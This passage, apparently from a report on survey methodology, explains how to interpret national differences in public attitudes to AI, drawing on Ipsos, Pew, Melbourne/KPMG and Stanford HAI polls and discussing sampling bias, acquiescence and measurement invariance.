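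The 2016 milestones provide little data for scoring regions separately, because only 24 to 52 people forecast each one and about a third of them had Asian degrees. In 2023 each task received about 250 forecasts, perhaps 100 of them from the Asian group. An analyst could pick a date, read each person's probability for that date from the fitted curve, and calculate Brier scores for both groups on the same tasks. If the Asian group just tends to give higher probabilities, the difference should be similar for tasks AI could do by that date and tasks it couldn't. If the group knows more about what is coming, its probabilities should be higher mainly for the tasks AI could do.

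## How to read national differences in public attitudes to AI

The general public's answers to survey questions about AI also differ between countries, often by more than 40 percentage points. In the 2024 AI Monitor, a yearly poll by the market research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Recalibration can't help here because opinions, unlike forecasts, can't be scored against what later happens. To judge how much of such a gap reflects a difference in opinion, readers need to look at who answered and how the same people answered other questions.

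### The main gaps

In spring 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries to agree or disagree with a series of statements. In Indonesia 85% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, as did 78% in Thailand, 42% in the United States and 40% in Canada. In the newest wave (Ipsos, 2026), 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries were excited about AI products and 52% were nervous, compared with 29% and 65% in North America.

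The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, uses a different format. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries that asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In every country, at most three in ten were mainly excited.

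The third large poll, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe.

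Many readers get these figures second-hand from the public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by the university's institute for human-centred AI. The originals are worth checking, because the chapter gives the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2025 as 59%, while Ipsos's own report gives 56%. Stanford also had figures for China, which Ipsos left out of its report, but even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, including China would have raised the average only to about 57%.

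### Who answers

In 13 of the 30 countries in the 2025 AI Monitor, more than half of respondents were excited about AI products. For 11 of those 13, including Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico, Ipsos warns that its online sample is more urban, more educated or richer than the population. The Indian sample covers only part of urban India. South Korea is the only one of the 13 whose sample Ipsos considers representative of adults under 75. Among the other 17 countries, Ipsos gives the same warning only for Ireland.

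Because of this overlap, a comparison of Indonesia with Germany is partly a comparison of well-connected Indonesians with Germans in general. But the overlap doesn't prove that the samples created the excitement, since people in fast-growing economies may well be more hopeful about technology.

Pew interviewed Indonesian adults in person at home and found that only 54% had heard or read even a little about AI. In Ipsos's Indonesian sample, 91% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share in any country surveyed. Ipsos's finding that 85% saw more benefits than drawbacks can therefore represent little more than half of Indonesian adults.

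Japan shows the reverse. Only 41% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that they understood AI, the lowest share of the 30 countries, yet 53% told Pew that they had heard a lot about it, the highest of 25. People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, but it seems unlikely that the public that has heard the most about it also understands it the least. Japanese respondents may be less willing to claim that they understand something.

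Ipsos's surveys in India suggest how much the interview method can affect results. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, and 65% were excited about AI products. In 2026 it interviewed Indians on its online platform, and 79% were excited. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 67% to 80%, while it fell in 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos surveyed in both years. Much of India's rise therefore probably came from the change of method, and Ipsos sensibly doesn't print the earlier Indian figures beside the new ones.

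Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed people online, with at least 1,000 respondents in each country, matched to the population by gender, age and region but not education. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated, and that the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but the controls don't account for any differences between, for example, educated Nigerians who take part in web panels and those who don't.

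Stanford also points out that AI use across whole populations shows the opposite pattern, rising strongly with national income. Both findings can be true because the other data cover only employees. How India compares with America therefore depends on which group is measured.

Even careful pollsters may use different methods to reach people in different countries. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them rich, and visited people at home in 10 others, most of them poorer. Most of its American respondents answered online. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) drew its American respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling, but it didn't do this in other countries.

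### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos asks people separately whether AI products make them excited and whether they make them nervous. A person who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both, so the pair is a rough test for acquiescence.

In Thailand 79% were excited and 58% nervous. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of Thai respondents agreed with both statements. In the United States, where 38% were excited and 64% nervous, the minimum is 2%.

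To see how far a habit of agreeing could explain the gap in excitement, suppose that the habit adds the same number of points to both answers, and that without it the two answers would have the same average everywhere. The Thai average is 68.5% and the American average is 51%, so the habit is worth 17.5 points. Excitement in Thailand is 41 points higher than in the United States, which leaves 23.5 points that the habit can't explain. The same calculation for four countries in 2025 gives:

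| | Excited | Nervous | Lead over the US in excitement | Lead left after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 42 | 31.5 |
| Thailand | 79% | 58% | 41 | 23.5 |
| India | 65% | 65% | 27 | 13 |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 8 | 21.5 |

The correction removes about half of India's lead and a quarter of Indonesia's. Japan's lead grows, because its two answers average 37.5%, against 51% for the US. Japanese respondents were excited more often than Americans but nervous less than half as often, and comparing only excitement would miss the difference in nervousness. About one in six Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products make them nervous, which fits the caution Japanese respondents have shown on rating scales for decades.

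These corrections are probably too large for India and Thailand, because people can sincerely feel both things. Ipsos thinks they do, and calls this "the Wonder and the Worry of AI". Another statement in the same poll supports this reading. 83% of Thais, 79% of Americans and only 67% of Indians agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. If Indians agreed with whatever a pollster put to them, they should have agreed at least as often as Americans.

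A habit of agreeing with survey statements is a poor explanation for the gap between China and the United States. According to Stanford, China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement in 2025, with nervousness below 50%, compared with 64% in the United States. A habit of agreeing would have made Chinese respondents report more nervousness than Americans, but they reported less.

Reluctance to criticise is harder to rule out. People who are wary of criticising a technology their government promotes will overstate their excitement and understate their nervousness. This widens the difference between the two answers, as real optimism would, so the correction can't remove the bias. The polls don't measure how common such caution is, in China or anywhere else.

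### When people have to choose

Pew asks people whether they feel more excited or more worried, so they can't agree with both. For each 2025 poll, the table subtracts the share giving the negative answer from the share giving the positive one, so a positive number means more excitement than worry.

| | Ipsos: excited minus nervous | Pew: mainly excited minus mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | +29 | +6 |
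| India | 0 | −3 |
| Japan | +17 | −12 |
| Indonesia | +37 | −18 |
| United States | −26 | −40 |

South Korea and the United States are near opposite ends in both polls, but Indonesia's results are harder to reconcile. By Ipsos's figures, at least 37% of Indonesian respondents were excited without being nervous, while Pew found only 14% who were more excited than concerned. Indonesia's lead over the United States in net excitement (the excited share minus the nervous or concerned share) falls from 63 points in the Ipsos poll to 22 in Pew's.

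Across the 21 countries in both polls, the correlation between the two columns is 0.47, or 0.45 if the Ipsos column uses raw excitement instead of the difference. Correcting for people's tendency to agree hardly brings the polls closer, so most of the disagreement between them must have other causes. Differences between the samples are the obvious possibility, at least for Indonesia. The wording also differs, and a person may be concerned about AI in daily life without feeling nervous about a product.

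Pew's format also makes countries harder to compare because people who prefer the middle of a scale can choose "equally concerned and excited". In South Korea 61% chose it and in Japan 55% did, compared with 38% in the United States. In India about a quarter of respondents gave no answer, which is unsurprising because fewer than half had heard of AI. The 16% of Indians who were mainly excited are therefore over a fifth of those who answered.

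### Does the same question mean the same thing?

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested measurement invariance for a short scale of attitudes to AI in Poland, Britain and the United States. The scale has four statements, which people rate from 1 to 10. The same grouping of statements fitted all three countries. Equal loadings fitted only after the researchers let the loading of one statement, that AI is positive for humanity, vary by country. Equal intercepts, which are needed to compare national averages, lowered the fit index by 0.025, well over the limit of 0.010, so they did not fit. The researchers advise against comparing the three countries' general attitudes on this scale.

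Whether Poles or Britons are keener on AI depends on the statement. On average, Poles agreed more strongly than Britons that AI will improve their lives (5.35 against 5.06), but less strongly that they will use it in future (5.83 against 6.19).

Translation may explain some of this. The Polish version of the statement about humanity offers two phrasings, separated by a slash, which mean roughly "is positive for humanity" and "brings humanity benefits". But the samples also differed. The British and American answers came from an earlier study, which recruited its British respondents through an online platform for research volunteers. A Polish polling company recruited the Poles, who were seven or eight years older on average. The test doesn't show which of these differences made the comparison fail, but it does show that comparisons can fail even among three fairly similar Western countries.

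Nobody appears to have used anchoring vignettes in a public poll about AI.

### Rules for reading a poll

**Before comparing levels between countries, it helps to compare the order of answers within each country.** Ipsos asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate, and whether they trust other people not to. In Singapore, 70% trusted AI and 71% trusted people. In Poland, 58% trusted AI and 33% trusted people. Trust in AI was higher in Singapore, but Poles trusted AI far more than they trusted people, while Singaporeans trusted both about equally. A general habit of agreeing raises both answers, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared within a country. Much of the effect of an unusual sample cancels out too, but not all of it, since richer and better-educated people may trust AI for reasons that don't apply to their trust in other people.

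**A difference between countries is more credible if it appears in polls with different formats.** In an Ipsos poll, 76% of Indonesians and 31% of Americans agreed with a statement that they trust their government to regulate AI. Pew asked how much trust people have, and 74% of Indonesians and 44% of Americans had at least some. The gap is 45 points in the first poll and 30 in the second, so it is safe to say that Indonesians trust their government more on this. It is not safe to say that Indonesians have a large lead in excitement. China's 44-point lead over the United States on benefits can't be checked this way because Pew's survey didn't include China.

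**A change within a country is more trustworthy than a single gap between countries, provided the pollster kept the method the same.** National answering habits and translations change slowly, so they mostly don't affect the trend when the same question goes to the same kind of sample. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, and to 52% a year later (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share of Germans who told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose from 42% in 2023 to 47% and then 49%. Both look like real changes in opinion.

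A one-year jump deserves less trust. Stanford highlights a 14-point rise in nervousness in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest of any country surveyed. But Ipsos's figures for India were 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so half of the rise only made up for a fall the year before. Sampling error can also produce several newsworthy changes a year by chance, since Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 5 points either way for countries where it interviews 500 people.
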